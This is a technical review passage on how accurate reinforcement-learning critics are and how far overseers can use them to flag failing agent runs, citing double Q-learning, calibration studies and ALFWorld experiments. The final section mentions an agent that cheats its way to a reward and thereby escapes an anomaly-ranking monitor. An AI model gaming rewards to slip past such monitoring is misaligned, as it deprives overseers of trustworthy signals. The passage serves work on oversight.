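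Thrun and Schwartz also calculated how accurate the network must be for Q-learning to find the best route. For a 60-step route with five possible actions at each step, they expected failure if errors exceeded 0.0094, less than 1% of the reward at the goal. The calculation makes pessimistic assumptions, but it explains why an error that looks negligible in one state can matter over many steps. More than thirty years later, *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as a pervasive error in algorithms that learn to control an agent, and one that can last throughout training.

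### Remedies, and the opposite error

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed an algorithm that keeps two sets of value estimates. It picks the action with the highest value in one set and reads that action's value from the other. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the chance error that made the action look good in one set has no effect on its value in the other. In the ten-action example, the result averages 0, the correct value.

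Van Hasselt showed that this double estimator can err in the opposite direction. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, again with standard normal errors. The true maximum is 1, but the ordinary maximum averages 1.20. The double estimator picks the worse action 24% of the time, so it averages 0.76.

A robot that chooses how strongly to turn each joint has infinitely many possible actions, so an algorithm can't compare them all. Actor-critic methods instead gradually adjust the policy toward actions that the critic rates highly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that under some basic assumptions this also leads to overestimation, because the policy ends up favouring actions that the critic rates too highly.

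"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" measured the effect by training a widely used algorithm, DDPG, on two simulated robots, a hopper and a two-legged walker. During training, it compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return from running the current policy for 1,000 episodes, starting from states the agent had visited. The estimates were clearly too high on both tasks. An actor-critic version of van Hasselt's method reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The two critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other's predictions, so their errors weren't independent.

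Many algorithms compute the critic's targets with a slowly changing copy of the critic, called a target network. In another experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues varied how fast this copy changed. With a fixed policy, the predicted values settled at similar levels at every speed. When the policy was learning from the critic, a fast-changing copy made the values diverge. An overseer can avoid this feedback loop by training a separate critic on a frozen policy, as Shan and colleagues did, because the policy can't drift toward the critic's mistakes.

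Fujimoto and colleagues' own remedy, clipped double Q-learning, trains two critics toward the lower of their two predictions:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\left(\hat Q_1(s', a'),\ \hat Q_2(s', a')\right)$$

The lower of two noisy estimates tends to be too low, for the same reason that the higher tends to be too high. Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, treat the two critics' errors as correlated normal variables. If both errors have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and their correlation is ρ, the formula they use simplifies to

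$$\text{average error of the minimum} = \mu - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}$$

where π is the number 3.14…, not the policy. Suppose each critic is too high by 0.3 on average, with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The minimum is then too low by about 0.10. If the two critics always made the same error (ρ = 1), the minimum would still be too high by 0.3, and the second critic would have been useless.

Saglam and colleagues also compared the value estimates of critics trained this way with the returns from 1,000 episodes. The estimates were too high at first and too low later. The gap kept growing for a simulated four-legged robot but levelled off for several other tasks.

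Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation to overestimation because a policy avoids actions with low values, so the errors don't spread through training. An overseer might also prefer it, because a value that is too low wastes some reading time, whereas one that is too high can hide a failing run. But if most values are too low, false alarms will take up the time available for real problems.

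In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020) give one of the clearest comparisons of the size of these errors. They trained four simulated robots with the same basic algorithm and changed only how the critic learned. They used the average discounted return over ten episodes as the true value, measuring it repeatedly during training. The table gives the average error relative to the true value, over five runs and between 1.5 and 3 million training iterations.

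| Critic | Humanoid | Ant | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single critic | +15.9% | +9.2% | +943.8% | +1.6% |
| Double Q-learning | −4.6% | −16.7% | −12.8% | −0.3% |
| Clipped double Q-learning | −10.2% | −4.1% | −1.5% | −1.0% |
| Distributional critic | +5.3% | +3.5% | +17.7% | −0.3% |

Duan and colleagues' own method, the distributional critic, predicts the spread of the returns as well as their mean. It updates the mean in smaller steps where the spread is large, which slows the build-up of bias.

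The figure of 944% is an outlier, with a standard deviation of 684 percentage points across the five runs. The walker trained with a single critic also performed badly, earning a final return of about 2,200 compared with about 5,900 for clipped double Q-learning, and a small true value inflates the relative error. The other errors in the table lie between 0.3% and 18%. All of them are averages over many states, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, and the values of individual states can be much further off.

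In the table, the same training method errs by 1% on one robot and 10% on another. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) found that the bias can also change during training. The paper's algorithm compares recent predictions with the returns that followed, then adjusts its correction for overestimation. The size of this correction differed widely between tasks and sometimes changed during training. An overseer therefore can't look up a training method's usual bias and subtract it.

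### Critics that take no maximum

PPO's critic learns from actions the policy took and never selects the highest estimate, so it avoids the bias that comes from taking a maximum. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) lists other sources of error that still affect it, such as the accumulation of approximation errors.

Fujimoto and colleagues show how this accumulation works. In each state, a critic has a Bellman error, which is its average TD error in that state. A critic's total error is the sum of the Bellman errors that lie ahead:

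$$V^\pi(s_t) - \hat V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta_t + \gamma\,\delta_{t+1} + \gamma^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

If each of the 200 remaining steps has a Bellman error of −0.002 and γ = 1, the critic overestimates the chance of success by 0.4. An error of 0.002 is far too small to notice against the ordinary variation within a run, so an overseer who checks only whether neighbouring predictions agree will miss the overestimate.

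*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined critics trained with PPO and with its predecessor, TRPO. On states held out from training, the critics closely matched their training targets, but their predictions of actual returns were off by about 50% on average for a simulated walker.

The two results are compatible because the training target contains the critic's earlier predictions. This experiment used λ = 0.95, so the target includes about 20 steps of real rewards on average and uses the old critic's predictions for everything after that. With γ = 0.99, rewards 100 steps ahead still carry substantial weight. A new critic can therefore match its targets by repeating the old critic's errors about later rewards.

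On the states used for training, however, the predictions were also close to the actual returns. This suggests that the critics had partly memorised how a few runs turned out. Each update used only 2,048 steps, and what the critics learned from those steps didn't carry over to new states. An overseer who tests a critic on the runs it learned from may therefore find it more accurate than it would be on new ones.

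These inaccurate critics still helped training. Agents trained without any baseline earned just over a tenth as much reward. Ilyas and colleagues also fitted a value function to the returns from 5 million steps of the current policy. Used as a baseline, it reduced the noise in the policy updates far more than the ordinary critic did, so the ordinary critic had learned only part of what it could have.

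The networks in this study were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 64 units each, so the 50% figure is weak evidence about a critic built from a language model. But developers still train critics on the same kind of target, so a low critic loss, even on held-out data, is poor evidence that the values are accurate.

### Calibration on competition mathematics

When values are probabilities of success, two standard measures of accuracy apply. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

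$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat V_i - y_i\right)^2$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins, for example from 0.6 to 0.7. In each bin it takes the gap between the average prediction and the share of successes, and then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{average prediction in } b - \text{share of successes in } b\,\right|$$

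Lower is better for both the ECE and the Brier score, but only the Brier score improves when a critic tells good states from bad ones. Suppose half of an agent's states have a 90% chance of success and the other half have a 30% chance. An exact critic has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.15. An uninformative critic that outputs 0.60 for every state also has an ECE of 0, but its Brier score is 0.24. Even the exact critic's Brier score isn't zero, because the outcome from each state is still partly random.

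*Start Classifying* (2026) used both measures to compare two ways of training a PPO critic. The standard critic outputs one number and is trained to minimize squared error. The alternative, called HL-Gauss, divides the range from −0.1 to 1.1 into 101 bins and outputs a probability for each. Each training target becomes a narrow bell curve covering two or three bins, and the critic learns to reproduce that curve. PPO uses the mean of the critic's distribution as the value, so the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

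When outcomes are 0 or 1, a critic trained with squared error would already learn the correct probability if it had unlimited data and training time. The researchers argue that the new loss gets closer to that probability in practice, where data are limited and the policy keeps changing. Having more outputs isn't enough by itself. When they trained a critic with the same bins but put each target entirely into one bin, the resulting policy solved 14.9% of competition problems on average, compared with 15.9% for the standard critic and 18.7% for HL-Gauss.

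The calibration test used answers to the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Cutting each answer at four points gave 7,680 partial answers, and the true chance of success of each was estimated from 256 continuations. These estimates have a standard error of about 0.03 at most, which is precise enough to expose large mistakes in the learned values. The test takes a lot of compute, because it requires nearly two million continuations.

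HL-Gauss had a Brier score 19.4% lower than the standard critic's and an ECE 18.4% lower. The largest gap between predicted and real success rates in any bin fell by 27.9%, from 0.42 to 0.30. This is a clear improvement, but an overseer relying on HL-Gauss could still encounter a range of predictions that differed from the real success rate by 30 percentage points.

The standard critic overestimated the value of partial answers that were likely to fail and underestimated the value of those likely to succeed. It did worst where the true value was between 0 and 0.5, with a Brier score of 0.296, compared with 0.121 for HL-Gauss. A constant guess of 0.5 would have scored no worse than 0.25 there, so the standard critic was less accurate than a constant guess on the likely failures that an overseer most wants to catch.

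Any critic that lacks information would show some of this pattern. The critic that always outputs 0.60 has an ECE of 0, yet it is too high on every likely failure and too low on every likely success. This happens because the comparison groups states by their true value, whereas ECE groups them by the critic's prediction, which is the only one of the two that an overseer knows. The standard critic also did worse on ECE, so missing information can't explain all of its error.

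The values also drifted during training. The study reports average advantages at four points. Because γ and λ were both 1, each advantage is the outcome minus the predicted value. Subtracting each average advantage from the outcome therefore gives the average predictions below, for right and wrong answers.

| Training step | Standard critic, right answers | Standard critic, wrong answers | HL-Gauss, right answers | HL-Gauss, wrong answers |
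|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 90 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 150 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 300 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

At step 30, a value of 0.4 from the standard critic would have been an unusually good sign. By step 300, the critic gave even wrong answers an average value of 0.60. The policy's improvement justifies part of this rise, but an alarm threshold chosen early in training would still have become useless.

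The researchers treat positive and negative advantages of equal average size as a sign of a balanced critic, and HL-Gauss comes close to that at step 300. This test is imperfect because, if a critic is right on average, the two sizes are equal only when half of the answers are correct. The comparison with reference values is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the success rate.

The table also shows that a critic can become better calibrated without becoming better at telling right answers from wrong ones. At step 300, the HL-Gauss critic's average value was only 0.08 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, while the standard critic's was 0.18 higher. Whether a critic can order the steps within one answer is a separate question. The evidence is also narrow, because the researchers trained only Qwen models with 4 to 7 billion parameters and measured calibration on one competition.

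### Reading a level from an inaccurate critic

Suppose an overseer inspects every run whose predicted chance of success is below 0.30. The table shows what happens to four invented runs if the critic's values are all 0.2 too high, or if each is only 40% as far from 0.5 as the true value.

| True chance of success | Constant shift of +0.2 | Compressed toward 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
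| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

An exact critic would flag the first two runs. The shifted critic flags only the first, and the compressed critic flags neither.

A constant shift is easy to find and correct. The average prediction over many runs exceeds the share of successes by 0.2, so the overseer can subtract 0.2 from every value or raise the threshold to 0.50. This correction works only while the shift stays the same. Given the drift in the mathematics experiment, the overseer should probably measure the shift again after every update to the policy.

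Comparing the average prediction with the average outcome can miss compression. If the true values are spread evenly around 0.5, the compressed critic's average is exactly right, even though it rates dangerous states too high and safe states too low. The overseer has to compare predictions with outcomes separately at low, middle and high values. If the states valued at 0.38 succeed only 20% of the time, the overseer can read 0.38 as 0.20. But if they succeed 38% of the time, the critic is already calibrated, and stretching its values would make them less accurate. Only a critic with more information could then separate the safe runs from the dangerous ones.

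State-dependent bias is harder to detect, because the critic can pass both of these checks. For example, an agent might work equally often on Python and Fortran projects, with true success chances of 0.8 and 0.2, while the critic outputs 0.5 for both. Half of all states valued at 0.5 then lead to success, so the ECE is zero, but the critic's estimate is wrong by 0.3 on every project. To find the error, the overseer must think to compare the two languages and have enough outcomes for each.

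The bias from taking a maximum over estimated action values varies by state, growing with the number of nearly equal actions and the number of steps remaining. Subtracting one state's value from another's therefore doesn't remove it. When an agent moves from a state whose value the critic overestimates by 0.3 to one whose value it estimates correctly, the prediction drops by 0.3 even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

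## Can a value function tell a good step from a bad one within the same task?

To find the step where a run went wrong, an overseer has to compare states within that run. A critic that separates easy tasks from hard ones may still be of little use for this. On mathematics problems, ordinary critics rank alternative next steps at chance or modestly above it, and critics that reason in words before giving a value do better. A critic's usefulness also depends greatly on how much its values for the alternatives differ. In a household game, an ordinary critic put only 57% of pairs of actions in the right order, yet the agent's success rate rose from 57% to 70% when the critic chose its actions.

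### Good at tasks, poor at steps

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested whether PPO's critics could identify the best next reasoning step. They trained language models on mathematics problems, had the policy propose five next steps from the same starting point, and estimated each step's reference value from 256 continuations. The critic passed if it gave its highest value to the step with the highest reference value, which random guessing would achieve 20% of the time. The critic of their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, stayed near 20% for most of training and improved only slightly.

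The five candidates must often have differed a good deal in their chance of success, even though most reasoning steps barely change it. Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested their own alternative to a critic, which by default averages the outcomes of nine fresh continuations from each state, and it picked out the best step with high accuracy throughout training. An average of nine outcomes is a rough estimate, so it would often have missed the best step if the candidates had been nearly equal.

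By the usual measure, these critics looked healthy. Explained variance compares a critic's squared errors with the spread of the true values around their overall mean:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(V_i - \hat V_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(V_i - \bar V\right)^2}$$

A perfect critic has an explained variance of 1, and PPO's critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with values that alternate between 0.8 and 1.0, and the other half are hard, with values that alternate between 0 and 0.2. A critic that outputs 0.9 at every step of an easy task and 0.1 at every step of a hard one has an explained variance of 0.94, even though it never distinguishes a good step from a bad one within a task. An overseer therefore can't conclude from a high score that the critic can locate a mistake.

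The critic's errors also grew as a solution progressed, while the sampling method's errors shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on what it has memorised, whereas later steps are more varied. If the same holds for agents that work for hours, the critic will be least reliable after the early steps, which means for most of the run.

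A wrong step can cause a large drop in the chance of success, which a critic should register. In one example, the model was given *f*(*x*) = 2*x* − 3 and *g*(*f*(*x*)) = 5 − 4*x* and had to find *g*(4). It set out to calculate *f*(4), when it needed the *x* for which *f*(*x*) = 4, and its estimated chance of success fell by 0.6 at that sentence. In another example, the estimate fell by 0.3 at one line of a simple addition of fractions and rose by 0.4 at the next, although neither line contained an error or an insight. Each estimate came from only nine continuations, so chance alone could explain much of that movement.

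In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic is more accurate than a simple baseline that uses the policy's average score on the problem as the estimate at every step. They collected about 5,000 partial solutions to roughly 1,000 mathematics problems from a frozen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained a critic of the same size. On unseen data, the critic's mean absolute error was 0.161, compared with 0.164 for the average of 40 attempts at each problem. On science questions, the critic did slightly worse than the average (0.220 versus 0.215). Even when they trained the critic on the test data, its error on the mathematics problems fell only to 0.152.

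Because two estimates can have the same average error and still disagree about individual states, Chen and colleagues also plotted the difference between the critic's value and the problem's average. Most differences were close to zero. The spread was wider for the critic that had not seen the data, which they attribute to insufficient training.

The benchmark's reference values each come from 20 continuations per state. If a state's true chance of success is 0.5, even a perfect estimate would differ from the reference by 0.09 on average. This noise raises every method's error and makes real differences between methods look smaller, but some are still visible. Numca, a simple method that averages the outcomes of runs that have produced the same numbers so far, beat the critic on the mathematics problems with an error of 0.136, so the runs contained information about individual steps that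 the critic did not extract. Numca had no such advantage on the science questions (0.217), where there are few numbers to match.

Matching the average on unseen data is still an achievement, because the average is computed from 40 graded attempts at the same problem. An overseer could use such a critic to identify which runs will probably fail, but it would offer almost no help in finding the step that caused the failure.

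### How values become flat

Li and colleagues use the term "value flattening" for when a critic's values barely change within an answer even though the true value does. They estimated the true value at 19 points in each of 64 answers from a 4-billion-parameter model, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. These estimates often jumped from one point to the next, while the critic's values hardly moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. As PPO training went on, the critic's average value for an answer became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but a shrinking share of the variation in its values came from differences between points in the same answer.

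They split a critic's squared error on a single answer into two parts. With bars for averages over the answer's *T* states,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(\hat V_t - V_t\right)^2 = \left(\bar{\hat V} - \bar V\right)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left[\left(\hat V_t - \bar{\hat V}\right) - \left(V_t - \bar V\right)\right]^2$$

The first part is the error in the answer's average value, and the second is the error in the rises and falls around that average. In the bug-fixing run, the true values were 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.25 and 0.30. A critic that output 0.50 throughout would have no error in the average, but it would miss the deletion of the configuration file. An overseer with enough reference values should calculate the second part separately, since that is the part that matters for locating a mistake.

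The training loss splits in a similar way. With γ and λ both set to 1, every state in an answer has the final outcome *R* as its target, so

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(\hat V_t - R\right)^2 = \left(\bar{\hat V} - R\right)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(\hat V_t - \bar{\hat V}\right)^2$$

The first term on the right is small when the average value is close to the outcome. The second is the variance of the values within the answer, so any rise or fall adds to the loss. The bug-fixing run failed, so *R* = 0. Its exact values average 0.50 and give a loss of 0.25 + 0.035 = 0.285, while a flat critic that always predicts 0.50 has a lower loss of 0.25.

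Despite this penalty, the exact values still give the lowest average loss over many runs, because runs in which the agent deletes the file fail more often. But registering the deletion reduces the loss only slightly. Just after step 3, a critic that ignores the deletion and always outputs 0.70 has an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.19 for the exact critic. Telling apart two equally common tasks with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, by comparison, reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.09. A critic with limited training data can therefore reduce its error much more by learning to recognise the task than by learning to recognise a rare mistake.

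The similarity of neighbouring states adds to the problem. In a language model, two successive states differ by a single token, and the critic's internal representations of them are nearly the same. The final layer of a critic multiplies the representation *h* by a list of weights to produce the value. The gradient of the squared error with respect to those weights is

$$2\left(\hat V_t - R\right) h_t$$

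If neighbouring states have similar representations and their values err in the same direction, their updates are nearly identical. A 5,000-token answer gives the critic 5,000 updates, but many of them push the values of a whole stretch of text toward the same outcome. Li and colleagues measured the gradients for these updates and found that they were less similar the farther apart the tokens were.

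Li and colleagues also reproduced the flattening in FrozenLake, a maze game in which the agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. The agent's moves are partly random, but the probability of success from each square is known, so the reference values have no noise. When they enlarged the maze without changing the training settings, the critic's values became less accurate and varied less from square to square. A simpler possible explanation is that the same amount of training provides less experience of each square in a larger maze. Either way, an overseer should expect worse resolution in environments with more states.

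Their remedy is to apply the critic's loss at only a few points, usually after 30%, 60% and 90% of the answer, with a fourth near the end of very long answers. The critic still outputs a value at every token. The error in the value's rises and falls was 36% lower at the first point than with the ordinary critic, 11% lower at the second and 21% lower at the third, so most of it remained. The trained policy's average score across seven sets of mathematics problems also rose, from 37.6% to 45.6%.

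The spacing of the points seems to matter as much as their number. Training with three, four or eight points worked well, but with 16 or 64 the rewards fell back toward ordinary PPO's. Three points at random positions gave a policy slightly worse than ordinary PPO's (36.6%). These comparisons measure the policy's performance, which is only indirect evidence of the critic's accuracy. Still, an overseer who trains a critic from scratch could easily try a few widely spaced points and measure whether they help.

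### Critics that reason before they score

An ordinary critic reads a partial answer and outputs a number without writing any intermediate reasoning. Shan and colleagues argue that this is too little computation to judge the answer well. They tested critics with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, training each size ten times from different random starting points. The average error was about the same at every size but varied sharply between training runs. An overseer therefore can't expect to make an ordinary critic more accurate by making it larger.

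Their theoretical argument comes from complexity theory. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, performs a fixed number of sequential operations to produce a single output. Some value functions require longer chains of computation than a transformer of any practical size is believed to manage, but writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. The argument shows that such hard value functions exist, but not that valuing ordinary mathematics solutions is this hard. The experiments give it some support, since critics that reasoned before giving a value had errors that fell steadily with size and varied much less between repetitions than those of critics that didn't.

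Shan and colleagues tested ranking by generating several continuations of the same text and checking how often each critic gave the best one its highest value.

| Number of candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The ordinary critic did better here than in the test by Kazemnejad and colleagues, but the models, problems and training methods all differed. Even the reasoning critic missed the best of eight candidates two-thirds of the time. The test scores picking the second-best candidate the same as picking the worst, so it doesn't measure how bad the errors were. An overseer is usually looking for the worst step, and neither experiment directly tested whether a critic can find it.

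In one example, a reasoning critic evaluated a model's attempt to find where two curves have parallel tangents. The critic valued the model's good start at 0.6. When the model then wrongly dismissed a valid solution, the critic identified the misconception in words and gave a value of 0.1. The ordinary critic's values were misleading at the same point. A written explanation is useful to reviewers because they can check it against the text, but a single chosen example is little evidence of how often such explanations are right.

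The reasoning critic outputs the chance of success in whole tenths, so it can't show a change of 0.03. Since most reasoning steps change the value very little, many neighbouring steps will receive the same rating. An overseer can still use the ratings to look for a few serious mistakes, but not to rank every step.

Shan and colleagues also measured the critics' errors on datasets that differed from the training problems. The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better.

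| Dataset | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems of the same kind | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH500 (easier mathematics) | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA (general science) | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The reasoning critic's advantage was larger on all three unfamiliar sets. The errors can't be compared between rows, because some sets are easier to predict than others. Li and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B-Base, the policy in this experiment, solves only about 7% of the AIME problems, so a critic that always outputs a value near zero is rarely far off. The table also shows only how accurate the predicted values are, so we don't know whether the reasoning critic keeps its lead in ranking steps when the problems are unfamiliar.

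On the familiar problems, the trained critic with 8 billion parameters had a squared error of 0.051, compared with 0.129 for GPT-5, which was not trained for the task. Because the critic reasons, training with it took about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as standard PPO. In a long run, an overseer might save computation by using a simpler score to select some steps and a reasoning critic to examine only those. That would fail if the simpler score missed the important steps.

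### Why a weak ranking can still choose good actions

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordinary PPO critic on an agent rather than on mathematics. The agent plays ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as finding a mug, heating it and putting it in a cabinet. It has 40 actions to complete each task. The critic estimates the chance of success once per action, from a prompt that contains the goal, the recent history and the latest observation.

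For the ranking test, Gao and colleagues picked random states and had the policy generate four actions at each. They tried each distinct action in a copy of the game, recorded the critic's value for the resulting state, and then had the policy finish the game three times from that state. This produced 195 pairs of actions with different success rates.

| Pairs of actions | Ordered correctly by the critic |
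|---|---|
| All 195 pairs | 57% |
| Half with the smaller gaps between the critic's values | 53% |
| Quarter with the largest gaps | 71% |
| One action succeeded three times out of three, the other never | 11 of 12 |

With this many pairs, the overall figure is barely distinguishable from chance. The result for the 12 clear-cut pairs is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%.

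In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues used the critic to choose the agent's actions. At every step, they tried out the policy's four proposals in a copy of the game and then carried out the one that led to the highest-valued state. The agent succeeded in 70.4% of 274 games, compared with 56.9% when it took the most common of the four proposals. Most of the gain came from the values of intermediate states rather than from spotting actions that complete the task at once. A control that chose such actions whenever they were available, and otherwise took the most common proposal, succeeded in only 59.5%.

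These results are compatible for several reasons. One is that the ranking test judges the critic against noisy success rates, each estimated from only three games. Suppose two actions have true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5. When three games are played after each action and the results differ, the better action has the higher measured rate only 63% of the time. An exact critic would therefore score 63% on such pairs, and nearer 50% on pairs that are even closer. The critic's score of 57% probably understates how often it ranked the actions correctly.

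A ranking test also gives every pair the same weight, but the agent's success depends mostly on a few consequential choices. Suppose an agent makes ten choices between two actions. In nine of them, the actions' success rates differ by 0.01, and the critic is right half the time. In the tenth, they differ by 0.40, and the critic is right nine times out of ten. The critic orders only 54% of the pairs correctly, but it achieves about two thirds of the improvement over random choice that an exact critic would. Small benefits also add up, because the critic helps choose every action in the game.

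Some of the improvement came from information the agent would not normally have. By trying an action in a copy of the game, the researchers could discover that a particular cabinet contained the mug. When they removed newly revealed objects from the critic's observations, success fell to 59.1%. An overseer reading a finished log always sees what each action revealed, but a rise in value after a lucky find is weak evidence that the decision was good.

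The critic may also have had an easier task than the critics in the mathematics experiments. Each action in ALFWorld produces a new observation, such as a list of objects or a message that nothing happened, but another line of mathematics often changes little that a critic could detect. If so, values may be more informative for agents that use tools than for models that only write text. Nobody has tested the two settings with the same model and critic.

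### Reading only the large gaps

If an overseer trusts a critic's comparison only when the gap between its values is large, "large" has to be relative to the gaps that critic usually produces. Half of the gaps in the ALFWorld test were below 0.008. For pairs of actions whose estimated success rates differed by at least 0.4, the critics that Gao and colleagues examined showed average gaps of only 0.02 to 0.10. An overseer who read the values as probabilities and inspected only gaps above 0.3 would find very few of these pairs. Sorting the gaps and starting with the largest is safer.

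Gao and colleagues developed a reliability gate, a way to decide how much weight to give gaps of each size. They use it during training, but an overseer could apply it too. For each task, the agent plays one complete game. The program then returns to three random points in that game, has the agent take a different action at each, and plays on to the end. Each successful branch yields a pair of actions from the same state, with a real outcome for both.

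The program sorts these pairs into three groups by the size of the gap between the critic's values. The boundaries are set so that about half of the agent's current choices fall in the lowest group and a fifth in the highest. For each group it calculates the average benefit of following the critic:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left(R_1 - R_2\right)\,\text{sign}\left(\hat V_1 - \hat V_2\right)$$

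Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the outcomes of the two actions, and the critic's values are those of the states that the actions are predicted to lead to. A pair counts +1 if the critic preferred the action that succeeded and the other failed, −1 if it preferred the one that failed, and 0 if both had the same outcome. The group's weight is

$$w = \text{clip}\left(\frac{n}{n+40}\cdot\frac{g}{0.05},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

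where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The first factor reduces the weight if there are few pairs, and a group with fewer than 20 gets no weight at all. Suppose a group has 60 pairs, of which the critic got 8 right and 5 wrong, while the other 47 had equal outcomes. Then *g* = 3/60 = 0.05, and the weight is 0.6. The program uses pairs from the previous four rounds of training, so the weights follow changes in the policy and the critic.

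In ScienceWorld, a harder text game with elementary science tasks, the critic preferred the better action late in training in 84% of the pairs with large gaps and different outcomes. It was close to chance in the other two groups. Many of the large gaps involved an action that made success impossible. One task asked the agent to select a non-living thing and then move it into a box. If the agent selected the air, it could no longer win, though the game continued. The critics from three training runs valued the state after selecting the air at 0.03 to 0.34, and the state after walking into the hallway at 0.54 to 0.80. The agent won none of the 24 games continued from the first state and 19 of the 24 continued from the second.

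Even in the group with the largest gaps, only about a third of the pairs had different outcomes in the later stages of training. A reviewer who replays a suspicious choice once with a different action will therefore often get the same outcome. The warning may still be right, because two actions with quite different success rates can easily both succeed or both fail in a single game.

Small gaps have some value. Gao and colleagues compared methods using one training run each. When they gave all gaps full weight, the agent's success eventually grew no faster than with ordinary PPO. When they used only the largest gaps, training was stable but the final result was worse than with the gate, which sometimes gave smaller gaps a little weight. Including them seems to have helped. Training can average a weak signal over thousands of choices, but an overseer reading one log can't, and so has less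 reason to use the small gaps.

The reliability gate measures how far an overseer can trust the gaps a critic shows, but not how many serious mistakes leave no gap. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the true value often changed sharply where the critic's value stayed almost constant, so an overseer who looked only at large changes in the critic's value would have missed those steps. To find out how often this happens, the overseer has to obtain reference values for steps where the critic's value barely changes.

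The gate compares two actions taken from the same state, but an ordinary log contains only the action the agent took. If the environment can't be copied or replayed, a second model can predict what an alternative action would have led to. Gao and colleagues still got a success rate of 66.4% in ALFWorld when the critic chose actions using such predictions. The predicted observation was exactly right in 99.7% of cases where it followed from what the agent had already seen, but in only 26% of cases where the action revealed new objects. For an agent searching through unfamiliar files, many of the alternatives worth checking would reveal things it hadn't seen.

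## When do errors in the values make an anomaly ranking misleading?

Two steps swap places in an anomaly ranking when the errors in their scores differ by more than their true scores do, so an error that all steps share doesn't change the ranking. But serious mistakes are rare, so even a critic that orders 92% of pairs correctly can still rank hundreds of harmless steps above a typical mistake. More accurate values would solve that problem, but they would not help if the critic predicts a reward that the agent can earn by cheating, because steps where the agent cheats successfully would then raise the value and rank as the least anomalous.

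### Errors that keep the order

An overseer who reads a list from the top uses only its order. Adding the same number to every suspicion score, doubling every score, or applying any other increasing function leaves that order unchanged. Only an alarm with a fixed threshold needs adjusting after such a change.

Distorting the values used to compute the scores is riskier. A constant offset preserves the order of all the drops except the last, but a nonlinear distortion, such as squaring the values, can reorder them. If the list is sorted by predicted failure, the offset must also be the same for every run. Suppose a critic is 0.2 too high on every Python project and exact on every Fortran project. Sorting all the runs by predicted failure would place the Python runs too low, but sorting them by drops would not, because the offset cancels within each run.

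For the general condition, let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the true suspicion scores of two steps, with *S*₁ the higher, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the errors in the critic's versions. The critic reverses the two steps exactly when

$$e_2 - e_1 > S_1 - S_2$$

Suppose the true scores of two steps differ by 0.1. Their ranking stays the same if both estimates are 0.5 too high, but it reverses if the estimate of the higher score is 0.06 too low and the estimate of the lower one is 0.06 too high.

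If no error exceeds ε in either direction, the ranking can reverse only pairs with a true gap of less than 2ε. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) derives the same limit for an agent choosing its best action. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply it to comparing two policies with one estimator. They note that the limit is pessimistic because the estimator makes similar errors on both policies, and these largely cancel.

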